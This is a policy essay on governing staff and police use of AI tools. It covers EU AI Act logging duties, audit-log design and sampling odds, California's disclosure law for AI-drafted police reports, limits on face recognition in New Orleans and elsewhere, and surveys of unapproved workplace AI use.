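The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also puts risks to safety and to fundamental rights into a single "high-risk" category. Under Article 6, the category covers AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as many medical devices, and a list of uses in fields such as employment, education, policing, migration and essential services. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data quality and human oversight, among others, and must be able to log events automatically.

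The Act has its own version of the principal-basis test. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The Act names four situations where this can apply: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already completed, detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human review, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. These conditions are more specific than "a principal basis", though summarizing a job application could still count as preparatory work.

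The provider, usually the company that develops the system, makes this judgement itself. It must document its reasons before it sells the system and show them to a national authority on request. The Act as adopted in 2024 also required it to register the system in an EU database. A US agency at least decides about its own use, whereas a European provider decides before its customers have started using the system and has a commercial reason to prefer the lighter category. The provider may never learn that an employer's recruiters have stopped reading the applications that the system summarises.

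The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

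## The case for recording use and auditing the records

No list of approved uses can anticipate everything staff will ask a chatbot, so supporters of recording and auditing want every use to leave a record that someone other than the user can check. A hospital committee does not have to predict that a doctor will ask which of two patients should get the last bed, as long as an auditor can later find the question, her name and the time.

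Companies that sell systems with audit tools have a commercial interest in this view. One is Flock Safety, which supplies US police forces with automated licence-plate readers. In *What Happens if a Law Enforcement Officer Misuses the Flock System?* (2026), the company concedes that officers can misuse its system but argues that permanent logs of who searched for what, when and why make misuse easier to detect and prosecute. It says that such logs often identified the officer in the reported cases.

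*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that after an AI error, organisations often cannot work out which version of the system was running or who approved it. It gives the hypothetical example of a health system where several patients with abnormal test results received late follow-up and clinicians had used AI to draft many of the notes. Investigators would want to know which version drafted each note and how often clinicians accepted a draft almost unchanged. A log could reveal a pattern that investigators would miss if they reviewed each complaint separately.

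*Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) makes the most far-reaching proposal, for software that would intercept an organisation's AI interactions, including those with unapproved tools, and produce audit records as a by-product. It does not test the design. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies on accountability for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and found that researchers had likewise argued for most of the proposed mechanisms without measuring them.

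### What a log has to hold

*ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a proposal for automated checks against the EU's AI Act, calls for each log entry to identify the AI system, the time, the input, the output, the operator and any risk flags. It treats a log as deficient if auditors cannot connect it to a particular version of the system. Auditors also need a stated reason and a case number to judge how staff use their discretion.

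| Field | Hospital example | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| User | A named doctor | Whether she had training and permission |
| Time | 14:10 on 3 March | Whether she was on duty |
| System and version | Letter-drafting chatbot, version 4.2 | Whether other users of that version met the same fault |
| Input | A question about two patients and one bed | Whether the use fits the approved purpose |
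| Output | A recommendation to admit the second patient | Whether the error began with the software or the doctor |
| Stated reason | "Discharge letter" | Whether the reason matches the input |
| Case number | The patient's record number | Whether she was treating that patient |

Software can fill in the first five fields, but the user usually supplies the last two and can falsify them. Free text lets a doctor explain an unusual use, but it also lets her type only "work", and thousands of differently worded entries are hard for an auditor to compare. A fixed menu makes entries easy to count. Flock Safety, for example, requires a standardised offence type for each search. But a dishonest user will pick whichever option looks most legitimate, and an honest user with an unusual task may find no accurate option. The case number is harder to fake convincingly because the auditor can compare it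 with a record that the user does not control.

Even a complete log may not show whether a use was proper. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, considers a bare log that records what happened, when, and whether the system permitted it. An auditor cannot tell from this log alone whether the person or program had valid authority at the time, because someone may have revoked that authority without the log recording it. The auditor also needs the history of who granted and revoked it. Janssen writes about AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, but the same problem arises with the doctor. The log shows that she asked about a patient, but an auditor would need the ward's staffing records to tell whether he was her patient. Janssen plans to test his claim by giving three panels of experts different amounts of this background, but he has not reported results.

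The log must also be protected against tampering. Ojewale and colleagues suggest linking its entries with hashes, which are short codes calculated from data. Each entry's code is calculated from its own content and the code of the entry before it. If somebody later alters an entry, its code no longer matches, and neither does any code after it. Somebody with full control of the log could recalculate all the codes, so it helps to deposit the latest one with an outside body at intervals. Hashes can't show whether an entry was true when it was written, so if the doctor gives a false reason, the log will preserve it.

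*ComplianceAtlas* also counts logging only a sample of uses as a gap. This is sensible because most of the cost of auditing comes from reading the records. A hospital that records every use but reads only a sample can still check an unread entry when a patient complains.

### How much a sample will find

Suppose that the auditor's software independently selects each logged use with a probability of 1%. An employee who misuses the chatbot once then has a 99% chance that nobody will look. If she misuses it *n* times, the chance that the sample misses every instance is 0.99ⁿ, so:

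Chance that the sample includes at least one misuse = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

If reviewers read a random 1% of the logs, the chance that they read at least one of 150 misuses is about 78%. But they must also recognise the misuse. If they recognise half of the misuses they read, each misuse has a 0.5% chance of detection, and the chance of detecting at least one of the 150 is 1 − 0.995¹⁵⁰, or about 53%.

| Number of misuses | Sample includes at least one | Reviewers detect at least one |
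|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% |
| 50 | 39% | 22% |
| 150 | 78% | 53% |
| 500 | 99% | 92% |

The last column assumes that reviewers have an independent chance of catching the misuse in each log, which is often untrue. If the employee always enters a plausible case number, reviewers who believe it once will probably believe it every time. If there is only a 50% chance that they can recognize her false entries at all, the probability of catching her over 150 misuses falls from 78% to 39%, and extra reviews could never raise it above 50%.

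A small random sample is therefore a reasonable way to find habitual misuse, but it will probably miss a single act. A 1% sample is more likely than not to include a misuse only if there are at least 69 of them. Finding no misuse in a sample also doesn't rule it out. If the hypothetical hospital's compliance office reads 108 of the month's 5,400 logs at random and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 2.7% of logged uses were improper. There could still have been nearly 150 misuses that month, even if the reviewers recognise every one they read.

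Auditors can improve these odds by choosing logs that look suspicious, and software can do the first sorting. Flock Safety sells a tool for this called Audit Assistance, and Ojewale and colleagues think a tool of this kind is necessary once a system generates millions of records. Suppose that 50 of the hospital's 5,400 logged uses are misuses. A random sample of 108 logs would contain one misuse on average. If software flags 60% of the misuses and 2% of the proper uses, it will flag 30 misuses and 107 proper uses. If the office then draws its 108 logs at random from these 137, it will review about 24 misuses instead of one.

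The software would miss the other 20 misuses, though, and nobody would look at them. The office could use 20 of its reviews for a random sample of unflagged logs, but it would then read about 19 misuses among the flagged logs instead of 24, and would need about a year of random reviews to find even one that the software had missed. Planting known misuses among the logs would show sooner which kinds the software misses.

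### Who reads the log

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that an organisation has to set up oversight deliberately, by naming the people responsible and training them. It distinguishes three layers of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct a single AI-generated report, a developer might watch for declining accuracy over many reports, and a compliance officer might enforce legal duties. These people need different information from a log. The developer can usually do without patients' names, while the compliance officer may need them to check whether a doctor had a professional reason to deal with a patient.

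Having a line manager review the logs costs the least, and the manager understands the work, but may be reluctant to report a practice that keeps the department on schedule. An outside auditor has less reason to protect the department, but may not recognise a clinical question that a competent doctor wouldn't need to ask. A hospital could let the auditor choose which logs to review and have a doctor from another department help interpret them.

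### The EU's logging duties

The EU's AI Act splits the duty to log between the provider of a high-risk AI system and the organisation that uses it, which the Act calls the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and deployer monitor the system.

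For most high-risk systems, Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not list the fields a log must contain. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), who worked with a bank's software and compliance staff, complain more generally that the Act gives providers detailed obligations but little operational guidance.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd by face. These systems must at least be able to log the start and end time of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The list does not include the reason for the search, a case number, or the name of the person who ran the search, unless that person also verified the result. If a police officer ran a former partner's photograph through the system and found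 no match, a log that met only this minimum would show when he searched and in which database, but not whose photograph he used.

The European Commission's *Article 26* covers part of this gap. When police search recorded material after the event, they must document each use in the relevant police file and show that record to the supervisory authorities on request. For a targeted search for a suspect or convicted person, they also need authorisation from a court or a similarly binding authority within 48 hours, unless the search is to first identify a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. An officer searching for a former partner would have no legitimate file in which to document the search.

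Deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers, and Article 21 lets national authorities demand the providers' logs. Six months is a short time for many harms to come to light. A rejected job applicant might learn only a year later that a recruiter's AI system had misread her application.

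The Act also has much stricter rules for keeping logs than for reading them. Deployers must monitor a system's operation according to the provider's instructions, but Article 26 does not expressly require anyone to review a sample of the logs. If those instructions do not mention log review, an employer could perhaps comply by storing the logs unread for six months and then deleting them. All of these duties apply only to high-risk systems and start in December 2027 at the earliest.

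### California's law on AI-written police reports

A log is little use to a reader who does not know that AI was involved. If a hospital discovers that one version of its chatbot tended to leave out allergies, it can search for AI-labeled notes and correct them. Without labels, it would have to check every note from that period or hope that it can trace each one through the log.

California applied this idea to police reports in SB 524, which became law on 10 October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB524*, 2025). Some police forces use software that drafts reports from body-camera audio. Supporters of the bill quoted in a California Legislature analysis complained that forces were trying out one such product, Draft One, largely in secret. Senator Jesse Arreguín, who wrote the bill, argued in *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI* that AI makes frequent errors and that a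 police report can influence whether someone loses their freedom.

*Penal Code section 13663*, published on Public.Law, requires each police agency to have a policy under which every report written wholly or partly by AI names each AI program used and prominently states that AI helped write it. The officer must sign the report to verify that she reviewed it and that its facts are true. The agency must also keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, together with an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any footage used to produce the draft.

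The first draft is the most useful of these records because a reviewer can compare it with the signed report and see what the officer changed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025) gives a medical example, in which a healthcare worker testified that an AI system had recorded a patient with HIV as an intravenous drug user after the patient mentioned pine needles in the yard. Anyone with the draft and the recording could trace that error to the software, but someone with only the signed note might blame the clinician or believe the claim.

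California's retention rule also suits its purpose better than a fixed number of months, because it requires the evidence to be kept as long as the document that might harm someone. The version of the bill the committee examined in July 2025 required the AI program to maintain the audit trail. The final law puts that duty on the agency, so the agency can't blame the software company if the records disappear.

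But the law does not require anyone to compare drafts with final reports or look at the audit trail, and the trail need not include the officer's prompts or the time of use. The law's definition of AI covers systems that write a report from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so the law seems not to apply when an officer types her notes into an ordinary chatbot and asks for a report.

### The cost of recording

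California's Police Chiefs Association and the Peace Officers Research Association opposed SB 524. Arreguín answered concerns about the burden by saying that existing products already print the notice, keep an audit trail and save the recordings. This is a fair answer for a force that buys such a product. Ojewale and colleagues make a similar case for AI development. They wrote a small open-source program that adds audit records to common AI software with few code changes, but they present it as a demonstration and have not reported on its use in a working organisation.

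The larger burden is on staff time. If staff at the hypothetical hospital spent 20 seconds entering a reason and a case number for each of the 6,000 monthly uses inside the rule, they would spend about 33 hours a month on it. That is far less than the 450 hours it would take to read every log, and the hospital could reduce it by letting staff open the chatbot from within a patient's record, which would fill in the case number automatically. But users may resent even a short form if the tool saves them little time. In a 2024 randomised trial cited by the Assembly committee, AI drafting did not measurably reduce the time officers spent on reports.

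### Sensitive data and workers' privacy

A full log of a hospital's chatbot would contain the details of thousands of patients as well as the staff's questions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common failure in which an organisation logs everything to help its engineers, keeps the logs indefinitely and then has to hand them over in a lawsuit.

European data protection law limits the personal data that organisations can log, even when they keep the logs to prove that they comply with it. Logging is a form of data processing, and the law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need. According to *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026), Belgian regulators reprimanded an organisation in 2022 because its logs held excessive information about people's requests for erasure.

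*Proof-of-Retention* (2026) offers a reply in principle in its discussion of organisations that share data with each other. After an exchange, outsiders can judge whether it respected people's privacy only if somebody has kept the relevant information. Likewise, if the hospital deletes the doctor's prompt at once, nobody can find out whether she pasted in a patient's history without good reason.

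The practical replies try to keep less data and show it to fewer people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends replacing most content with hashes, keeping the full text only in certain cases, such as when the output became an official record, and deleting text sooner than the basic facts of each use. Employees could read their own entries, auditors could read all of them, and engineers would see only technical data. The system would also record who had read the log. Ojewale and colleagues also prefer recording basic facts to raw text, and would keep fuller logs under tighter control.

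These measures limit what an audit can find. An auditor can use a hash to confirm that a copy of a prompt is genuine, but not to read the prompt. With only the user, the time and a hash, she could notice that a doctor used the chatbot 300 times in one night, but not that he asked it to choose between two patients. Hashes also protect short entries poorly, because anyone who knows the method can hash every possible patient number and look for a match. A workable compromise might be to keep full prompts for two or three months, long enough for auditors to draw and read their sample, and to keep drafts that end up in a signed document for as long as the document is kept.

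Patients gain from such limits more surely than employees do. Ojewale and colleagues warn that logs must not become an excuse for surveillance of workers, and a hospital could promise to use its logs only to investigate misuse and unsafe output. But a manager could use the same logs to find out which nurses are slow. The AI Act gives employees limited help. It requires employers to tell workers before subjecting them to a high-risk AI system at work, but that duty does not clearly extend to a nurse whose own prompts the hospital stores. If the nurse's representatives had the right to see a record of who opened the logs, they could at least check whether the hospital had kept its promise.

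## The case for restricting the use by law

Some critics of police surveillance believe that certain uses of AI are so easy to abuse that an organisation cannot regulate its own use, however good its logs are. They want a judge, a legislature or another outside body to decide in advance whether to allow the use, or to ban it altogether. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, takes this view of licence-plate readers. After analysing millions of police searches, some of them about noise complaints, it blamed the lack of a warrant requirement for "a culture of unrestricted access" to data on where people drive. Michael Soyfer, a lawyer for residents suing San Jose and Norfolk over such systems, says in the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* that officers who need no warrant will predictably abuse their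 access.

Writing for a coalition of 25 organisations that it leads, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) called US immigration officers' use of a face-scanning phone app "dangerous, ripe for abuse" and demanded that they end it immediately. The coalition complained about errors, but said the practice would be just as disturbing if the app were 100% accurate. If that is right, no amount of testing before deployment would answer the objection, because a more accurate app would also make it easier to track protesters.

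### How the legal limits work

Under a warrant requirement, a judge decides whether the police may carry out a search. In the United States, an officer must swear to facts that make it reasonable to expect evidence of a crime, and must describe what she wants to search. A detective who wanted to know where a car went last Tuesday would have to name the car, the crime and the date. An officer tracking his former wife would have to lie under oath to a judge outside his department. EFF points out that police investigating serious crimes can already ask a judge for location data from mobile phones, so the procedure would be familiar.

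A ban requires no decisions about individual cases, but it prevents good uses as well as bad ones. A moratorium is a temporary ban, and its strength depends on who declares it. *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee* (Morales and Gutierrez, 2026) describes a February 2026 meeting at which a member of the city's police oversight commission asked whether officers were still using face recognition. A police inspector said they were, "as needed", and the department turned out to be borrowing the technology without any internal procedures. The next day the department announced a moratorium and said the chief would ban all use. But the department called the moratorium voluntary, and a chief can withdraw his own directive more easily than a council can repeal a law.

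An elected council can also require police to get its approval before they buy or use a system. In Lawton, Oklahoma, the council approved a policy on face recognition before the police had bought any, according to Biometric Update's *Police policy on facial recognition use earns OK in Lawton*. Cincinnati's council asked in September 2026 for an ordinance that would require its approval for surveillance contracts and limit how long police keep data and who they share it with. One reason, council member Ryan James said in WVXU's *Police tout use of surveillance tech as Council considers restrictions* (2026), is that the people making these decisions will change and he may not trust their successors. However, a council usually approves a system rather than each search, so it might buy cameras to solve shootings and never learn that officers also use them to investigate loud music.

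Short retention limits what anyone can search. If a city deletes plate records after 30 days instead of a year, an officer has about 8% as much history to look through. This limit works even when nobody is watching the officer, as long as the records are in fact deleted. It hampers investigations that start late, and Cincinnati's interim police chief, Adam Hennie, wants to keep some data for longer. A deletion rule should treat the log of searches separately from the plate records, since deleting the log would protect an officer who misused the records. Retention limits do little about live face recognition, which compares a face with a watch list as the person walks past.

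### Why decide before the use

An audit finds misuse only after it has happened. If an officer looks up his former partner's car in March and an auditor reads the log in June, the officer may by then have been following her for three months. Auditors also often work for the organisation that benefits from the searches. A police chief who finds misuse, for example, has to discipline one of his own officers and perhaps defend the system to the public.

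If a search requires a judge's prior approval, the officer has to wait until the judge has time to read the application. Under an audit system, improper searches continue when the auditor is too busy to read the logs. Prior approval therefore requires the officer to justify the search, and the person the officer wants to track does not have to discover it and complain.

This advantage depends on someone actually reviewing the requests. Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches* describes a watchdog's findings about the New York police, who needed approval to run face searches in other organizations' image collections. Over two years, the department logged 98 approved requests and no refusals, with little explanation of why anyone had approved them. Every request may have been justified, but no one can tell from the records. Judges may also approve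 nearly every request they receive, but an officer has more reason to drop a bad one if someone outside the department will read it.

Prior approval also takes a lot of staff time when searches are common. One New York police unit ran about 26,000 face recognition analyses in 2025. If each had needed an hour of police time for an application and 15 minutes of a judge's time to read it, the work would have occupied about fifteen police staff and four judges for the year. New York could manage that, but it would be absurd to put the same effort into approving a clerk's request to have a chatbot shorten a letter. The case for warrants therefore covers a few powerful uses and does not extend to most everyday use in offices and hospitals.

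### The EU rule on live face recognition

The EU's AI Act contains a detailed version of prior approval. Article 5, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, bans police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; or to find someone suspected of a listed serious offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

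Suppose that police want cameras at a railway station to look for a murder suspect. They could do so lawfully only after several steps:

1. The country passes a law that permits such use and says which purposes and offences it covers. Without that law, the exceptions do not apply.
2. The police assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database.
3. They send a reasoned request to a court or an independent authority whose decisions are binding. It must be satisfied, on objective evidence or clear indications, that the use is necessary and proportionate, and strictly limited in time, place and the people it affects.
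4. If the cameras report a match, the police cannot arrest the man on that basis alone. Under the European Commission's guidelines, two trained people must separately confirm the match, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.
5. The police notify two regulators of the use. The regulators report to the Commission each year, including how many requests the courts or authorities decided and with what result.

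In a justified emergency, the police can start using the system at once but must request authorisation within 24 hours. If the court refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. The European Commission's *Recital 35* calls for "express and specific authorisation" of each use, which seems to rule out a standing permit.

Sweden's parliament passed a law of this kind in 2026. Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition* reports that police there need a court's permission, with the same 24-hour rule for emergencies, and that the national privacy regulator supervises them. The law expanded police powers, because without it the EU ban would have applied in full. Its supporters were responding to gang violence that had killed 23 bystanders in three years.

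### What happened in New Orleans

A legal limit, like an internal policy, can fail because no one can act on a violation that nobody has seen. Passing a statute does not by itself ensure that use is logged or that anyone reads the logs. New Orleans has one of the clearest documented examples.

The New Orleans city council banned police use of face recognition in 2020, a month after journalists reported that officers had been using it despite years of denials, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*. In July 2022, after a rise in homicides, the council voted to allow it for certain crimes. Its draft rules required officers to get a judge's approval for each request and to swear that they had exhausted all other means of identifying the person. But the criminal court's judges objected that nobody had explained the technology to them, and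 the council dropped the requirement for a judge's approval, as The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022) reports. It still required police to report their requests every quarter.

The New Orleans ordinance let police use face recognition only to search for specific suspects in violent crimes and barred its use as a "surveillance tool". For each search, officers had to send a still image to a state centre, where at least two examiners had to agree on any match. Yet from early 2023 officers also received alerts from Project NOLA, a nonprofit that has no contract with the city and is run by Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) revealed that more than 200 Project NOLA cameras compared passers-by with a watch list and sent the names and locations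 of possible matches to an app on officers' phones.

Project NOLA claimed these cameras had contributed to at least 34 arrests. The police reports to the council included none of them and listed only one arrest through the official route since October 2022. If the group's count is right, the council was told of one arrest in 35, and anyone relying on the reports would have thought police hardly used the technology. Nobody can verify the count, and a police sergeant told The Washington Post that Lagarde sometimes exaggerated his system's role.

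The courts had little chance of noticing either. In most of the cases for which the newspaper obtained detailed records, officers had not disclosed the face recognition match in their reports, and a defendant cannot challenge a match he does not know about. The city's chief public defender, Danny Engelberg, added that a private group, unlike the police, had no duty to share such evidence.

The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, halted the alerts in April 2025. She said a captain had identified them as a potential problem during a review, although the newspaper had begun requesting records about them in February. She announced a formal review and promised to stop anything the ordinance did not allow. Her department said it did not "own, rely on, manage, or condone" officers' use of Project NOLA's AI. The district attorney, Jason Williams, compared an alert to a call from a neighbour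 who sees a crime from her window.

Williams's comparison works when Lagarde spots something and calls the police unprompted, but much less well when a detective sends him a picture and asks for help, as officers often did. In one case, a detective investigating a stolen phone sent Lagarde stills of the thief. Project NOLA found a possible name, and once police had an arrest warrant, Lagarde added the man to the watch list. The cameras detected him a few days later.

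European law would face a similar dispute. The EU ban covers private bodies that police entrust to act for them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 28*, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that it does not cover those detecting crime on their own behalf. The ban therefore seems to apply when the detective makes a request but not when a call is unprompted, even though the cameras and the watch list are the same. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* points out that member states can close this gap by extending the ban to private bodies.

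After police stopped receiving the alerts, Project NOLA's staff still received them and passed suspects' locations to officers by phone, text and email. Lagarde said in Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) that he was also still sending matches to the state police and federal agencies. A council member had proposed an ordinance to let city police use live face recognition, but withdrew it in August 2025.

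In *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, Stanley (2026) cites emails showing that officers were still sending photographs to Lagarde in November 2025. The researcher who obtained the emails filed a complaint, but the department dismissed it, saying that such requests were not a "use" of face recognition. Stanley works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which opposes the technology, and he concedes that he has no proof of use after November. But under the department's interpretation, an officer could benefit from a search without having to report it.

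### Speed and solved crimes

Police have a serious case for live alerts. Investigators in New Orleans complained that the state centre took too long and often found no match. Kirkpatrick told the council that her department had "seen the benefit of a real-time immediate alert", according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*. She said that after ten inmates escaped from the city's jail in May 2025, face recognition helped police identify one of them the same day. *Face value* (Schirm, 2025), a local television report, also credited Project NOLA with helping police track fugitives and close major cases.

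In Cincinnati, Hennie called surveillance technology a major factor in reducing crime and pointed to a near-record low number of homicides. That is weak evidence, because violent crime had fallen across much of the United States, including in places without the same tools. Individual arrests are better evidence that the cameras can help, but they do not show how many arrests police would have made anyway or how many innocent people the cameras flagged. The missing reports weaken the police case, because proper records of the alerts would have given the council a success rate and an error rate.

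The need for speed is also less of an objection to prior approval than it first appears. Police can often ask for permission when they put a wanted person on the watch list, before a camera triggers an urgent alert. In the stolen phone case, they already had an arrest warrant at that point, and a judge could have considered the camera search at the same time. Police cannot plan ahead for a jailbreak, but the EU's 24-hour rule would let them start searching immediately. Permission would be harder to get in the stolen phone case, because theft, to which the man eventually pleaded guilty, may not be serious enough for the EU exception.

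### Making a legal limit visible

New Orleans could have written its law to cover receiving a match as well as running a search. Officers would then have had to report each alert, whoever owned the camera. A duty to tell defendants about any match would have given defence lawyers a reason and a chance to check it. In New York, a police investigator asked a fire department official to run a protester's face through a commercial system. The New York watchdog later recommended that searches through outside agencies require formal authorisation and auditable records.

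These duties are not self-enforcing, since an officer who hides an alert from the council can also hide it from a defendant, but they give more people a way to catch him. They would not help someone an officer tracks but never charges, because there would be no trial at which to disclose anything.

The 2022 ordinance still had some effect. The captain, the newspaper and the complainant could judge the alerts against it, and Kirkpatrick cited it when she switched them off. In Milwaukee, the department had no procedures to break, so pressure on the department came from the commissioner's question and public anger instead.

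New Orleans has since relied on police reporting again. *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the council unanimously required quarterly public reports on police drones. Police have also continued to receive face recognition results from private systems. In The Lens' *Recognition is powerful. Accountability is even more powerful* (2026), a local charity worker writes that a casino's system wrongly linked him to a crime and that the casino passed the information to police. A law that covers only the searches police run themselves would not require anyone to tell the council about his case.

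## How much use goes unseen, and do bans reduce it?

The hypothetical hospital's oversight gap was easy to calculate only because its total of 10,000 monthly uses was assumed. A real hospital could count the questions staff put to its approved chatbot, but it would have to guess how many they typed into their own phones. That guess affects the choice of remedy. The approved tool's logs contain most of what an auditor needs if unseen use is rare, but they mainly describe staff who were already following the rules if it is common. Opponents of bans also claim that a ban drives use out of sight without reducing it.

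Investigators can ask managers, poll staff by name, survey people anonymously, read network records, run documents through software that detects AI writing, or plant a trap. Every method misses some uses. At one conference, three methods applied to reviewers under the same ban gave figures of 1.5%, 22.5% and about half.

### Asking managers and polling staff

Managers are the easiest people to ask about unseen use, but they may not know how much there is. For *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), the congressional auditor GAO surveyed 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers. It asked whether each agency had owned a face recognition system at any time from January 2015 to March 2020, and whether its staff had used another organisation's system since April 2018. GAO chose the shorter period for borrowed systems because some agencies had warned that they did not track this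 use and that some staff would have to answer from memory.

Twenty federal agencies, with about 120,000 officers in total, reported owning or using a face recognition system. Twelve of them used only systems owned by others. Fourteen agencies used face recognition in criminal investigations, and all fourteen had used systems from outside the federal government, such as a state's database or Clearview AI, a commercial service that searches photographs from the public internet. Thirteen of the fourteen had no way to track which outside systems their staff used. The exception was Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which was drawing up a list of approved systems and preparing log-in sheets for supervisors to check.

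Officials at one agency told GAO that their employees did not use non-federal systems. The agency then polled its staff and found they had run more than 1,000 searches on one such system. Another agency had to poll its field offices, where staff relied on memory, and officials could not promise that the answer was complete. The IRS's criminal investigators said they did not track outside systems because they did not own them, and the Postal Inspection Service said that a system's owner was responsible for governing its use. But the owner may know nothing about the case a federal officer is working on.

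The mistaken denial casts some doubt on the 22 agencies that reported no face recognition, since an official who has never asked his staff can say no in good faith. GAO's test was also fairly undemanding. An agency could pass by knowing which systems its employees used, even if it didn't know how often they used them. *Facial Recognition Technology* (Wright, 2022) reports that three agencies had begun tracking outside systems by June 2022.

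Staff know whether they have used AI, but if they answer a poll under their own names, they have to trust their employer not to punish them. Mandatory disclosure has the same weakness. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), which publishes medical journals, requires authors to declare their use of AI. Fewer than 25% disclosed it, according to *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025). The AACR rule did not prohibit using AI, so an employee who has broken a ban has even more reason to keep quiet than those authors did.

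### Surveys of shadow AI

Employees may be more candid with an outside pollster, and most published figures on shadow AI come from such surveys. Recent surveys put the share of workers who use unapproved or self-chosen tools between 27% and 76%. The lowest figure, in Butler's *Shadow AI in government* (2026), comes from a survey by her employer, Thomson Reuters. The highest comes from a poll by the careers website Resume Now, described in HCAMag's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*. Surveys by the security company BlackFog, covered in SecurityBrief UK's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026), and by the security news site Cybernews, covered in Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*, fall between the two. An academic survey led by the University of Melbourne asked a related question about breaches of policy, and University of Melbourne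 and KPMG (2025) published the Australian results.

| Sponsor | Sponsor's business | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters, 2026 | Information and software for professionals | Professionals across industries | Using AI tools their organisation has not sanctioned | 34% overall, 27% in government |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025 | University, with a consulting firm | Australian employees | Using AI in ways that contravene policies and guidelines | 44% |
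| BlackFog, 2026 | Security products | 2,000 UK and US employees of firms with over 500 staff | Using AI tools at work that their employer has not approved | 49% |
| Cybernews | Security news | Over 1,000 US employees | Using AI tools their company has not formally approved | 59% |
| Resume Now, May 2026 | Job-search services | 1,020 employees | Using AI tools for work that they found themselves | 76% |

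These surveys measure different things. Resume Now counted anyone who had found their own tool, which was 76% of respondents, but 52% of respondents had employers who supplied no AI tools or only free public ones. At least 28% must belong to both groups, because the two figures add up to 128%. Employees in that position who want to use AI have little choice but to find a tool themselves, and they may not be breaking any rule.

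The Melbourne question differs in that it counts an employee who pastes a client's name into an approved chatbot against the rules, but not one who uses an unknown chatbot at a company without a policy. The Cybernews results suggest the second situation is common. Only 10% of its respondents said their company strictly prohibited shadow AI, while 23% said it had no policy, 16% did not know whether it had one, and 16% said it actively encouraged the practice. Even if everyone under a strict prohibition had broken it, at least five in six of the people using unapproved tools would not have known of any strict ban at their company.

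BlackFog's results depend heavily on what counts as "approved". About a third of its respondents used the free version of a product whose paid version their company had approved, and they may have disagreed about whether that was approved use. 51% had connected AI tools to other work systems without the IT department's approval, slightly more than the 49% who said they used unapproved tools, so some must have connected an approved tool in an unapproved way, which the 49% figure doesn't include.

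All five surveys also count the people who use unapproved AI, but the size of the oversight gap depends on how many times they use it. If 490 of a hospital's 1,000 staff each ask an unapproved chatbot one question a month, the hospital has 490 unapproved uses that month. If they each ask ten questions on each of 20 working days, it has 98,000. A survey would report 49% in both cases.

Several sponsors gain when employers worry about shadow AI. BlackFog sells software meant to stop data from leaving a company. Okta, which sells identity and security software, says 52% of workers use unapproved AI, according to HCAMag. Butler recommends that agencies buy carefully vetted tools, and Thomson Reuters sells AI tools to professionals. These commercial interests are a reason to prefer a survey whose designers have less to gain, though they do not explain the whole spread in the estimates, since the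 highest figure comes from a careers website.

The Melbourne study is the best candidate for estimating unseen use, although KPMG, which collaborated on it, advises companies on AI. It surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). Of the employees surveyed, 58% said they intentionally used AI at work, and almost half admitted using it inappropriately, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. In the Australian results, 51% had presented AI-generated content as their own. These figures are nearly two years old, and they could be too low because people who present AI content as their own may also be reluctant to admit other inappropriate use in a survey.

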